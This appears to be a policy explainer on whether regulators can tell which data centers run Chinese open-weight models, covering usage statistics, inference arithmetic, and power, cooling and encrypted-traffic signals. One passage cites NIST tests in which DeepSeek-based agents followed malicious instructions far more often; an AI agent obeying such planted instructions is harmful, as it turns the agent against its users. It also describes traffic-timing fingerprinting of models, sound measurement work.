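# Can regulators tell which data centers are running foreign open-weight AI models?

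## Who runs foreign open-weight models, and where

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model and run it on their own hardware. Chinese companies publish many of the most popular ones, including Alibaba's Qwen family, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Companies in other countries run them on domestic chips to write software, answer customers and do most other things a language model can do. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) found no blanket US ban on this in force as of July 28, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) noted in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. A regulator may still want to know where these models run. Its ability to find out depends a good deal on whether it examines chips and power use, a cloud company's records, or the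 model's own files and outputs.

### What a company gets when it downloads a model

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a description of how to combine them. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts text well. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Software first splits the user's text into tokens, which are fragments of words and the unit companies use to meter and price usage. It then passes the tokens through a long series of multiplications with the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

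Even a large open-weight model can fit on a single disk. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, according to *The ATOM Report*, a survey of about 1,500 open language models (Lambert and Brand, 2026). At one byte per weight, that is about 671 gigabytes.

A developer publishes the weights by uploading them to a public repository with a configuration file and a license. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires, though people often call such releases "open source". The missing information hardly matters for running the model, since the weights are enough.

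Model weights are a file of numbers and cannot contact anyone. The company running the model provides the software that does the computation, and can get it from a supplier with no connection to the developer. The model runs just as well on a server with no internet connection, so ordinary use requires no contact with China. The developer isn't notified when someone starts using the weights and cannot turn them off. However, the small programs and settings that sometimes come with the weights can pose a risk. TechRepublic mentions a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for loading models, through which a malicious configuration file could run code on the user's machine. A careful company therefore inspects what comes with the weights.

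DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet, and those customers send every prompt to DeepSeek's servers. "Using DeepSeek" can therefore mean either buying this access or running downloaded weights on other servers, and the Chinese company receives data only in the first case.

A model's origin is the country where the developer that trained the original weights is headquartered. Lambert and Brand also sort models by headquarters, but call the method an imperfect proxy because it ignores the nationality of the people who did the work. Origin is harder to trace once others change the weights. A derivative is a model that someone makes by further training, compressing or merging another model's weights. If an American firm trains Qwen further on legal documents and sells the derivative under its own brand, its origin is still China.

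Nobody has a firm count of derivatives. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional commission that reviews US-China economic and security relations, put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 100,000 in March. In August, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of over 300,000. In December, *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the autumn report from Hugging Face, the largest repository, gave a figure of over 170,000. Growth cannot explain a rise followed by a fall, so the counting rules must differ. Lambert and Brand find derivatives through a tag on the model's page that names its parent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) relied partly on hand-collected annotations. Neither method catches a derivative that its maker never uploads.

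### From the repository to the building

An American start-up that wants to sell access to a DeepSeek model would probably first look to Hugging Face, which holds more than 3 million public models and lets users download them with an ordinary web request. It could also use another repository, such as ModelScope, or copy the files from someone who already has them. Lambert and Brand point out that a firm that downloads a model once and keeps it on its own infrastructure can add just one download to the public count, even if the deployment is large. Cloud companies may also store copies for their customers.

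The start-up, now the host company, loads the weights into its servers' memory and opens an endpoint, the network address where the model receives requests and returns answers. Its customers may connect directly or through a marketplace. OpenRouter, the best-known marketplace, lets developers reach models from dozens of labs through one connection, often with several hosts competing to serve the same model. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), the number of companies serving models on the platform grew from 78 to 131 during the year.

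The servers may belong to someone else. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a cloud provider rents out computing power and the customer installs and runs its own software on it. The start-up in the example would choose, download and start the model, and the provider would supply working machines. Cloud providers also sell managed model services, in which the provider installs and runs a named model for its customers, so the host and the operator are the same company.

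A landlord may also be involved. In colocation, a building owner rents out space, power and cooling for servers that the customer owns. The cloud operator might rent space this way or own the building. The start-up might instead rent a cage for its own servers, without a cloud operator.

Each company in this chain deals mostly with those directly above and below it. The landlord bills the cloud operator for floor space and electricity and has no contract with the start-up. The operator has a contract with the start-up but not with the people who send questions to the model. DeepSeek, which trained the model, may not know that any of them exist. It therefore helps to distinguish two levels of information. The facility level covers what someone can learn about a site from its building, meters and outside connections, without access to the software on its machines. The operator level covers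 what the company that runs the machines or the cloud service can learn from its records and telemetry, the measurements that the machines report as they work.

### How much use there is

OpenRouter has the most detailed public figures on which models people use. Its annual study covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 through November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of that period and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Seven of the ten biggest open-weight developers on the platform are in China. Their models handled 83% of open-weight tokens over the whole period and 87% over the last eight weeks, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study. Multiplying 78% by 87% suggests that Chinese open-weight models now handle around two-thirds of all OpenRouter tokens.

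A weekly ranking gives a lower figure that is consistent with this. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reported that in the week to November 22, the Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens and the American ones for 19 trillion. Both sums exclude models ranked below ninth.

Those figures include users everywhere. Among American companies alone, Chinese models handled about 58% of OpenRouter tokens in July 2026, three times the share in mid-January, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

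Price explains much of the shift. The Hugging Face report, as summarized by 凤凰网科技, puts leading open models two to five months behind closed ones on some benchmarks. It gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Low prices also make open models' share of tokens larger than their share of spending. Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of the money customers spend on OpenRouter.

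The bigger problem for a regulator is what these numbers omit. Yicai Global says they exclude developers' own paid services, cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own premises, so a bank running Qwen in its own server room would not be counted. Token counts by model also don't show where the chips are. A request for a DeepSeek model might go to DeepSeek's own servers or to a host in Texas, so nobody can convert the 58% into a number of American machines.

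Evidence from other platforms is thinner. Open-weight models of all origins handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, an American platform for building and hosting web applications, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The article also reports that half of the Fortune 500 have deployed their own private or open models on Hugging Face. Neither figure separates Chinese models from the rest, but both suggest that open-weight models have spread well beyond hobbyists and small start-ups.

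Download counts are the other common measure, and they also favor China. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones, with China taking the lead in the summer of 2025. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of its downloads at 41% over a year. The ranking is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Rai reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, while Lambert and Brand counted 942 million for Qwen from November 2023 to March 2026. Their figure for February 2026 was about 154 million Qwen downloads, and six months at that rate would total less than a billion. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in method, because Lambert and Brand track only text-generating models and filter out suspicious spikes in the older data.

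Most downloads are also of small models. About three-quarters of those that Lambert and Brand tracked were for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, many of which can run on a good laptop. Automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same file also inflate the totals. The large models that run in data centers make up a small part of the count. This may be why Qwen, which comes in many small sizes, leads in downloads while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter.

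### Three questions and three customers

A regulator might want better information than this for several reasons. A government that bars certain models from its own purchases needs a way to check that its agencies and contractors comply. A security agency may want to know which services depend on a flawed or deliberately manipulated model. TechRepublic cites tests by NIST, the US standards agency, in which AI agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American reference models. Export-control officials want to track how much computing power Chinese firms can rent. Some officials may simply want to measure how the country's chips are used.

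Some of these aims depend on where the chips are, some on who the customer is, and some on which model runs. Knowing one of these facts reveals little about the other two. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. An American app developer who buys access directly from DeepSeek is nearly the opposite case, with an American customer, a Chinese model, and chips wherever DeepSeek keeps its servers.

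Tan separates whom a cloud rule should restrict from what it should restrict. In that debate, "what" means the kind of activity, such as training a frontier model as opposed to streaming video, and not which model is used. Two servers can both answer questions from the public while one runs a Chinese model and the other an American one.

Three hypothetical customers illustrate the differences. Each rents one server from the same IaaS operator in the same American data center. Each server has eight identical GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Eight recent GPUs have enough combined memory to hold a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

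The domestic host is an American-owned US firm that serves a Chinese-origin model to paying users. The Chinese-owned customer rents the same chips, which US law allowed as of May 2026, according to Tan. It may well run Qwen, but it could just as easily run gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The domestic developer is an American company that trained its own model from scratch and serves it.

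| | Where the chips are | Who owns the customer | Which model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic host | United States | Americans | Chinese-origin |
| Chinese-owned customer | United States | A Chinese company | Chinese, American or any other |
| Domestic developer | United States | Americans | Its own, American-origin |

All three have the same address. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires sellers to verify who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, would identify the Chinese-owned customer if it worked as intended. It would not flag the domestic host, the only one of the three certain to be running a foreign model.

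## What the hardware does when it serves a model

The three customers rent identical servers, so any difference a regulator could measure must come from the work those servers do. To serve a language model, a server mostly reads numbers from memory and multiplies them. The number of operations the chips perform and the number of bytes they read describe most of that load. Anyone can estimate both from the configuration that developers of open-weight models publish with the weights.

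### One request, step by step

Before the domestic host can answer requests, its server copies the model's weights from disk into GPU memory, the fast memory attached to each GPU. The weights normally stay there for as long as the host offers the model. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the software divides the weights among the server's eight GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over fast internal links.

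The server first processes all the tokens in a user's prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step draws on the earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token separately. For attention, the server calculates a set of numbers called keys and values for each token and keeps them in GPU memory to avoid recalculating them. This store, called the key-value (KV) cache, grows with the length of the conversation.

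The server then generates the answer one token at a time, in a phase engineers call decode. For each new token, it reads weights from memory, does a small amount of arithmetic with them, and adds an entry to the KV cache.

Prefill is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic (compute-bound), while decode is limited by how fast it reads data from memory (memory-bound). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a server generating a single answer uses each weight only once per step, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle while data loads. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that for Alibaba's Qwen3, decode reads about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

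Idle arithmetic units cost money, so hosts process many users together in a batch. In each step, the server reads the weights once and uses them to add one token to every user's answer. Each user needs a separate KV cache because each has a different conversation. A bigger batch therefore spreads the reading of the weights over more users but doesn't reduce how much KV cache the server reads for each one.

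### Operations and bytes

Most large open-weight models now use mixture of experts. Each feed-forward step contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) describes the version in DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to build R1. Nearly every layer has 256 experts, and each token uses nine, eight picked by the router and one that is always on. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them, called active parameters, for any one token. The remaining experts still occupy memory, though the server doesn't have to read them for that token.

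The number of operations follows from the active parameters. Each active weight multiplies one number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 74 billion operations per token. This estimate excludes the operations needed to compare each token with the stored context, which can add substantially to the total in long conversations.

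For memory, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the shortest possible time for a decode step:

minimum step time = (bytes of weights read + bytes of context read) ÷ memory bandwidth

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. Real steps take longer. The size of the stored context depends on the design of the attention step, and for the most common designs it is:

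context bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation. IBM's Granite 4.1, a 30-billion-parameter model, has 64 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, it stores 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB, for every token of conversation.

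DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values before storing them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses this method. For each token, it stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or about 69 KiB in total. That is roughly a quarter of Granite's figure, even though Kimi K2.5 has more than 30 times as many parameters.

### A Chinese and a French model compared

The Chinese company Tencent released Hy4 in 2026. The French company Mistral AI developed Mistral Large 4 and says in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* that it trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure. The configurations come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalog of model designs, and from Mistral AI's documentation, *Mistral Large 4*.

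Suppose a server's eight GPUs together have 1.5 terabytes of memory, read from it at 64 terabytes per second and perform 30 quadrillion operations per second. These are round figures for recent hardware. Suppose also that the host stores each weight in one byte and serves 256 users at once, each with 10,000 tokens of context.

| | Tencent Hy4 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | China | France |
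| Total parameters | 770 billion | 1,050 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 49 billion |
| Experts used per token in a layer | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | 4 of 128, plus 1 shared |
| Operations per token | 98 billion | 98 billion |
| Memory for weights | 770 GB | 1,050 GB |
| Stored context per user | 0.95 GB | 0.83 GB |
| Arithmetic for one 10,000-token prompt | 33 ms | 33 ms |
| Minimum decode step, 256 users | 13 ms | 17 ms |

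The operation counts match exactly because the active parameter counts do, but published parameter counts are accurate only to within a few percent. Raschka lists 52 billion active parameters for Large 4. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, attributes the difference between counts to whether they include the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

Decode times depend on how much of the weights the server reads at each step. Both models use 1/32 of their routed experts for each token, so a single user's token requires about 49 GB of weights. But when the server processes 256 tokens in a step, different tokens use different experts. If the router spreads them evenly, the chance that a given expert goes unused in a step is (31/32)^256, or about 0.03%, so the server reads nearly all the weights at every step.

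Reading the context adds little because both models use versions of DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each new token attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones. Excluding the small index that selects those tokens, the context read is about 50 GB across the whole batch for Hy4 and slightly less for Large 4. Dividing roughly 820 GB for Hy4 and 1,090 GB for Large 4 by the bandwidth gives 13 and 17 milliseconds. The arithmetic in the same step takes less than one millisecond for either model.

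Both models are memory-bound in decode and compute-bound in prefill on this server. The server can perform about 470 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Decode requires 31 operations per byte for Hy4 and 23 for Large 4, while prefill of the long prompt requires about 1,270 for Hy4 and 930 for Large 4.

Every difference in the table comes from the models' engineering, and neither formula depends on where the developer is based. Large 4 takes longer per step because it has 36% more weights to read. It stores less data for its context because it has 72 layers to Hy4's 78 and shares some of that data between layers.

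A third model makes size an even less reliable sign of origin. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has 49 billion active parameters but 1.6 trillion in total, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The French model is larger than one of these Chinese models and smaller than the other.

### Shared designs

Developers often describe Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3 (since replaced by Large 4) as close copies of DeepSeek-V3's architecture, and the published configurations largely support this. SK Telecom's A.X K2, a Korean model, has an expert layout even closer to DeepSeek-V3's.

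| | Headquarters | Total / active parameters | Layers | Routed experts used | Width of each expert | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 671 / 37 billion | 61 | 8 of 256 | 2,048 | 74 billion |
| Kimi K2 | China | 1,040 / 32.6 billion | 61 | 8 of 384 | 2,048 | 65 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 675 / 41 billion | 61 | 4 of 128 | 4,096 | 82 billion |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 688 / 33 billion | 61 | 8 of 256 | 2,048 | 66 billion |

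Kimi K2 has 50% more experts than DeepSeek-V3 but otherwise keeps much of its design. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language survey, places both models on the same main line of development.

*Mistral 3 large* is a discussion thread about adding Mistral Large 3 to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models. One commenter there called the model essentially DeepSeek-V3 with different names for the blocks of weights and added support for images. The configuration that ApX lists supports this anonymous comment, which would be weak evidence alone. Mistral Large 3 has half as many experts as DeepSeek-V3, and each is twice as wide, so the total width is the same (128 × 4,096 = 256 × 2,048). If its always-on expert is also twice as wide, that would explain more than half of the gap between its 41 billion active parameters and DeepSeek-V3's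 37 billion.

DeepSeek-V3 is within 1% of the total size of Mistral Large 3, the French model, and 35% smaller than Kimi K2, the other Chinese model. The loads from DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3 can fairly be called "almost identical", since their operations per token differ by about a tenth. That description is too strong for Kimi K2, which needs over 50% more memory than either at the same number format.

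SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch for the Korean government's "Sovereign AI" project, which aims to reduce reliance on foreign systems. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits DeepSeek for the model's latent attention and sparse attention. DeepSeek published these methods openly, so a company that wants to avoid relying on Chinese weights can still use Chinese model designs.

Raschka's catalog includes a German-English model from July 2026 that reuses the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano without modification, but its developers trained new weights on different data. The two models have the same number of layers, experts and stored values. A GPU takes the same time to multiply by either model's weights, so at the same settings their loads should be nearly indistinguishable.

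Designs also vary widely within each country. Among large American models in the catalog, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra stores 12 KiB for each token of context, while a model from Thinking Machines Lab stores 484 KiB. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores about 7 KiB and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro stores 350 KiB. Designs can also change substantially between one developer's releases. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 did and 10% of the KV cache. A regulator who had learned to recognize DeepSeek's load from V3 would have had to learn it again for V4.

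The catalog leaves out most of the American competition because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the configurations of their leading closed models. A regulator therefore cannot calculate what load to expect from those models. A load that matches no published Chinese model could come from a closed American one or from a privately altered version of a Chinese one.

### The same software

The domestic host and the domestic developer probably also run similar serving software, the program that loads the weights, forms batches, manages the KV cache and returns the answers. Two widely used open-source options are vLLM and SGLang. Nvidia says both had instructions for running DeepSeek-V4 on its Blackwell chips the day the model was released. Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, a download page for compressed versions of the French model, lists both as compatible, along with llama.cpp.

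Switching to a model from another country takes little effort. In vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide*, the command that starts the server consists of the program's name, the model's name and some settings. To serve DeepSeek-V3 instead, a host would change the model's name and perhaps a few settings. Much of the code running on the GPUs would be the same, since the two models perform such similar calculations.

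Some developers offer foreign models alongside their own. Mistral AI's documentation, for example, lists GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3, which come from the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. So even if regulators know that a server belongs to a European developer and runs that developer's usual software, they can't conclude that the model is European.

### What the host can change

The host controls several quantities in the formulas, and these can change the load more than the choice of model does. One is the number format. Developers usually train with 16 or 8 bits per weight, but a host can round the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model, gives its size as 1.1 terabytes at 8 bits and 223 GB in the most compressed version, which keeps 91% of the accuracy on Unsloth's main measure. Compression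 can therefore shrink Mistral Large 4 to a fifth of its 8-bit size, while the gap between it and Hy4 is only 36%.

Rounding also makes it harder to identify a model by its size. DeepSeek publishes the experts of V4-Pro at 4 bits per weight, so its 1.6 trillion parameters take up somewhat more than 800 GB. Hy4 has fewer than half as many parameters but takes up 770 GB at 8 bits per weight. Someone who could measure only the memory their weights occupy might easily confuse the two models.

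The format can determine which chips the host needs. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, that model runs at 8 bits on one server of Nvidia's H200 or B200 chips, and at 4 bits on one server of the older H100 or A100. The choice of chip also affects energy efficiency. Nvidia says its GB200 system delivers 30 times more performance per watt than the H200 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at similar speed for each user. That is a vendor's figure for its own new product, but even a much smaller gain would outweigh most differences between models.

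Context length varies even more. A 1,000-token chat with Hy4 takes up about 0.1 GB of KV cache, and a conversation that fills the model's million-token limit takes up about 100 GB. A host answering short customer-support questions would therefore use far less memory per conversation than one serving software agents that read whole code repositories, even if both ran the same model.

Batch size depends on both traffic and the host's settings. The example server reads about 49 GB of Hy4's weights for each token it produces with one user, but only about 3 GB per token with 256 users. An observer who doesn't know how many users are connected can therefore mistake one model at busy and quiet times for two different models.

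Hosts also use shortcuts that change the balance between prefill and decode. When many prompts begin with the same text, the server can save the KV cache for that part and skip most of the repeated work. Mistral AI charges about a tenth of the normal input price for text its servers have already processed. Hy4 comes with a small second model that predicts several tokens ahead, so the large model can check them together instead of generating them one at a time. The host can turn such features on or off without changing which model it serves.

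Suppose a regulator nevertheless had perfect measurements of one of the three servers, and knew the number format and batch size. The regulator could then calculate the model's total parameters from the memory in use, and its active parameters from the bytes read for a single token. If the results were 770 billion and 49 billion, Hy4 would be a good guess among published models. It would still be a guess, because an American developer could train new weights with the same architecture, much as SK Telecom did with most of DeepSeek's, and keep them private. The regulator would also have to look up who made Hy4 to learn its origin, because the hardware load can only help narrow down a model's size and architecture.

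## What power, cooling and network traffic reveal from outside

Measurements from outside a building are much coarser than readings from a single server and usually combine many servers. They can show that a data center exists, roughly how big it is, and sometimes whether it is training or serving a model. Of the signals below, only encrypted network traffic has let researchers tell one model from another, and those researchers had advantages that an observer of a shared building would mostly lack.

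| Signal | Typical detail | Who holds the data | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Objects under a meter across, with new images every few days or weeks | Imaging companies, planning offices | Existence, approximate size |
| Utility meter | One reading every 15 to 60 minutes | Utility, building owner | Size, overall use |
| Fast power meter | Two or more readings per second | Whoever installs it | Training or inference, in simulations |
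| Cooling | Changes over minutes | Building operator, water utility | Size, overall use |
| Encrypted traffic | Size and timing of each packet | Internet provider, network operator | Activity, and possibly the model if the observer can separate conversations |

### Buildings and permits

A satellite photograph shows the buildings, the cooling equipment and any substation beside them. Permit files can add the floor area, the number of backup generators and the size of the grid connection. An observer can estimate from the power supply how many chips the site could run. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum draw of a server with four Nvidia H100 GPUs at 3.52 kilowatts (kW). A building that can supply 10 megawatts (MW) to its servers could therefore power about 2,840 of them, or some 11,400 GPUs. The building may be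 half empty, and newer chips that draw more power would lower the count.

Power density suggests whether a data center's chips do AI work. According to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), a server rack draws 7 to 10 kW in a traditional data center and 30 to 100 kW in an AI data center. Companies often build AI sites for either training or inference, so regulators may be able to learn a site's purpose from a press release when they can't tell from a photograph.

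Some researchers have tried to estimate the split between training and inference at individual sites. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads retrieved material and extracts figures for each site, including the numbers of training and inference chips, their power draw and their hours of use. These figures are estimates, not meter readings, so they depend heavily on what companies have disclosed, and they do not include which AI model a site runs.

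### Training and inference at the power meter

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute in sync for part of a second, exchange results, and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Inference servers are not synchronized this way, because each one processes its own users' requests and the mix of requests changes at every step.

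Training and inference also draw power differently over longer periods. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load at hourly resolution, with thousands of chips running near full power for days or months. Training power can still drop to 20–25% of full power within seconds and recover just as fast. Inference power varies randomly with demand.

At the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, Vercellino and colleagues read the power sensors in their servers' processors ten times a second while the servers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 70B, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion, and answered prompts with Llama-3 70B. When 16 servers trained Stable Diffusion, their total power swung between about 12 and 48 kW, especially when the software paused training to test the model by generating images. When a single server answered prompts, its power rose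 from about 0.4 kW when idle to about 2.8 kW at 25 prompts per second, then stayed near that level as more prompts arrived. Programming questions and ordinary conversation produced similar curves. The researchers tested only one language model for inference, so their results can't show how much power use differs between models.

They then used these measurements to simulate a year at two sites, minute by minute. One was a 10 MW building running many small training and fine-tuning jobs, and the other was a 1 MW building serving language models. Both showed a daily cycle, with activity rising in the morning. When 40% of servers were in use on average, the ratio of peak to average power was nearly the same, at 2.06 for the training site and 2.04 for the inference site. At 60% and 80% use, the ratios differed by no more than 0.03. There was a clear gap only at 20% use, 2.56 against 1.79. One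 enormous training run would probably stand out more than this mix of small jobs, but an ordinary training site and an ordinary inference site can look much alike on a slow meter.

A faster meter could do better. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five-minute recordings from a facility meter. In each recording, either one large training run or inference used 90% of the computing power, and smaller training jobs used the rest. They searched for the once-a-second rhythm with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of the undisguised large training runs and falsely flagged 1% of the inference recordings.

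That result requires a meter that takes at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading per second, and to 32% with readings averaged over a full second. A utility meter that records one value every 15 minutes cannot detect the rhythm, which would require at least 1,800 readings in that time.

All of this evidence comes from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues haven't checked the inference part of their simulation against real measurements. Their method also responds to any strong, regular cycle, and they warn that servers dedicated to reading prompts or processing a large batch of stored requests could produce one without any training. Even if the method works as well on real buildings, it couldn't distinguish the domestic host, the Chinese-owned customer and the domestic developer when all three are serving models,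 because it would correctly classify each of them as not training.

### Why one meter hides the model

A facility meter loses detail in two ways, by averaging over time and by adding up servers. Hy4 and Mistral Large 4 illustrate the loss over time. From the minimum step times calculated earlier, the example server can take at most about 77 decode steps per second with Hy4 and 59 with Large 4. Suppose the server's power rises and falls slightly with each step. If the meter averages over a window of τ seconds, the fraction of a ripple at frequency f that remains is:

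remaining fraction = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|, which is at most 1 ÷ (πfτ)

The meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose for detecting training is far too slow to pick up the rhythm of individual tokens. With a half-second window, no more than about 1% of either ripple remains, and the meter would need more than 150 readings per second to follow the faster one.

Adding up servers removes more. Suppose a building has N similar servers whose power fluctuates independently, each by a typical amount σ around its average. At any moment some are above their average and others below, so much of the fluctuation cancels:

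fluctuation of the total ≈ √N × σ

Average power grows in proportion to the number of servers, N. The simulated 1 MW site has 284 servers, so its average power is 284 times that of one server, but its random fluctuation is only about 17 times as large. Relative to average power, the fluctuation is therefore about 17 times smaller than for one server. For a 10 MW building with 2,840 servers, it is about 53 times smaller.

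Synchronized changes in power draw add up instead of canceling. If all 284 servers pause at the same moment, the meter registers the full drop, so the rhythm of a large training run can be visible there. The daily cycle is visible too, because many users wake up and go to work at similar times. A model's decode pattern cancels out, even if every server in the building runs the same model, because the servers don't take their steps at the same time.

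A single customer also uses very little power compared with the whole building. One of the laboratory's servers adds about 2.4 kW when it goes from idle to fully busy, while the total power of the simulated inference site at 60% use had a standard deviation of about 150 kW. Much of that variation is the daily cycle, which an observer could estimate and subtract. The observer would still have to distinguish one server's changes from those of the other 283 servers, and a change in power could come from extra users as easily as from a new model.

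When a data center has several tenants, its total power use can't show which tenant is running which model. Suppose the domestic host and the domestic developer swapped models, and each model kept its users and settings. A different customer would then be running the Chinese model, but the total power would stay exactly the same because the two tenants' servers are identical.

A building with a single tenant and a single model avoids that problem but has another:

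energy used for answers = tokens produced × energy per token

A power meter measures only total energy use, not the number of tokens produced or the energy used per token. A model that needs twice as much energy per token would use the same total if it produced half as many tokens. Even an observer who knew the number of tokens would have to allow for the host's chips and settings, which also affect energy per token.

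Metering power closer to the hardware makes it easier to separate customers. A landlord may have a meter for each rack or cage, although Vercellino and colleagues note that colocation companies often have little information about power use at that level. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment with a probe on a single GPU's power cable, which took readings about a million times faster than a typical facility meter. The experiment distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, but knowing the type of work doesn't identify the model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud provider's non-confidential records can also show the type of work, along with the amount of computing, but that more detailed facts require access to the customer's code and data.

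### Heat and water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. For a water-cooled system, the operator can calculate the heat from the flow and the rise in temperature:

heat in kW ≈ 4.2 × liters of water per second × temperature rise in °C

Removing 1 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 24 liters per second, so the heat load can be calculated from the water's flow rate and temperature rise. An outside observer might instead estimate the load from the number of cooling towers, the temperature of their exhaust or the site's water bill. These estimates are less certain because the power and water a cooling system needs also depend on its design and the weather.

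Cooling can show that a building is active and roughly how hard its servers are working, but it adds almost nothing about the model beyond what the power meter recorded. The heat comes from the same electricity, and the water, pipes and metal take time to warm up, which smooths out rapid changes. Kimpson and colleagues treat cooling as one possible cause of slow drift in the power reading, separate from the faster signal they want to find.

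### Encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words that pass between a user and a model, but an observer on the connection can still record the size, direction and timing of each packet of data. Packets also carry addresses, so an internet provider can sort a building's traffic by connection, but nobody can tell from a shared electricity meter how much each customer used.

Total traffic volume is a poor guide to what a building does because text takes up little data. At its theoretical maximum speed, the example server running Hy4 would produce about 20,000 tokens per second for its 256 users. At 4.5 characters per token, that is less than one megabit per second of text, which is less than a typical video stream. Sending each token in its own packet multiplies the volume, but a server full of chips can still generate less traffic than a small video site.

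Network traffic from downloading a model's weights may reveal more than months of traffic from its answers. An internet provider that recorded 770 GB arriving from Hugging Face could compare that amount with the published file sizes of popular models. A match would be a useful lead, but it wouldn't prove that anyone ran the model. The provider would also have to be monitoring the right connection on the day of the download, and a host that copies the weights from its cloud provider's internal storage may leave no such record outside.

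Identifying a model from its answers requires finer detail. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured the time between tokens for 16 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On the same consumer GPU, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 took about 9.9 milliseconds per token, and an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model took 3.1. Models of similar size also differed in how regular their timing was. The researchers trained a classifier on 36 features of packet timing and size, and also tested it on ten proprietary models through their websites. They reported that it stayed accurate over a local network, the internet and a virtual private network. They recorded all the traffic on the user's side.

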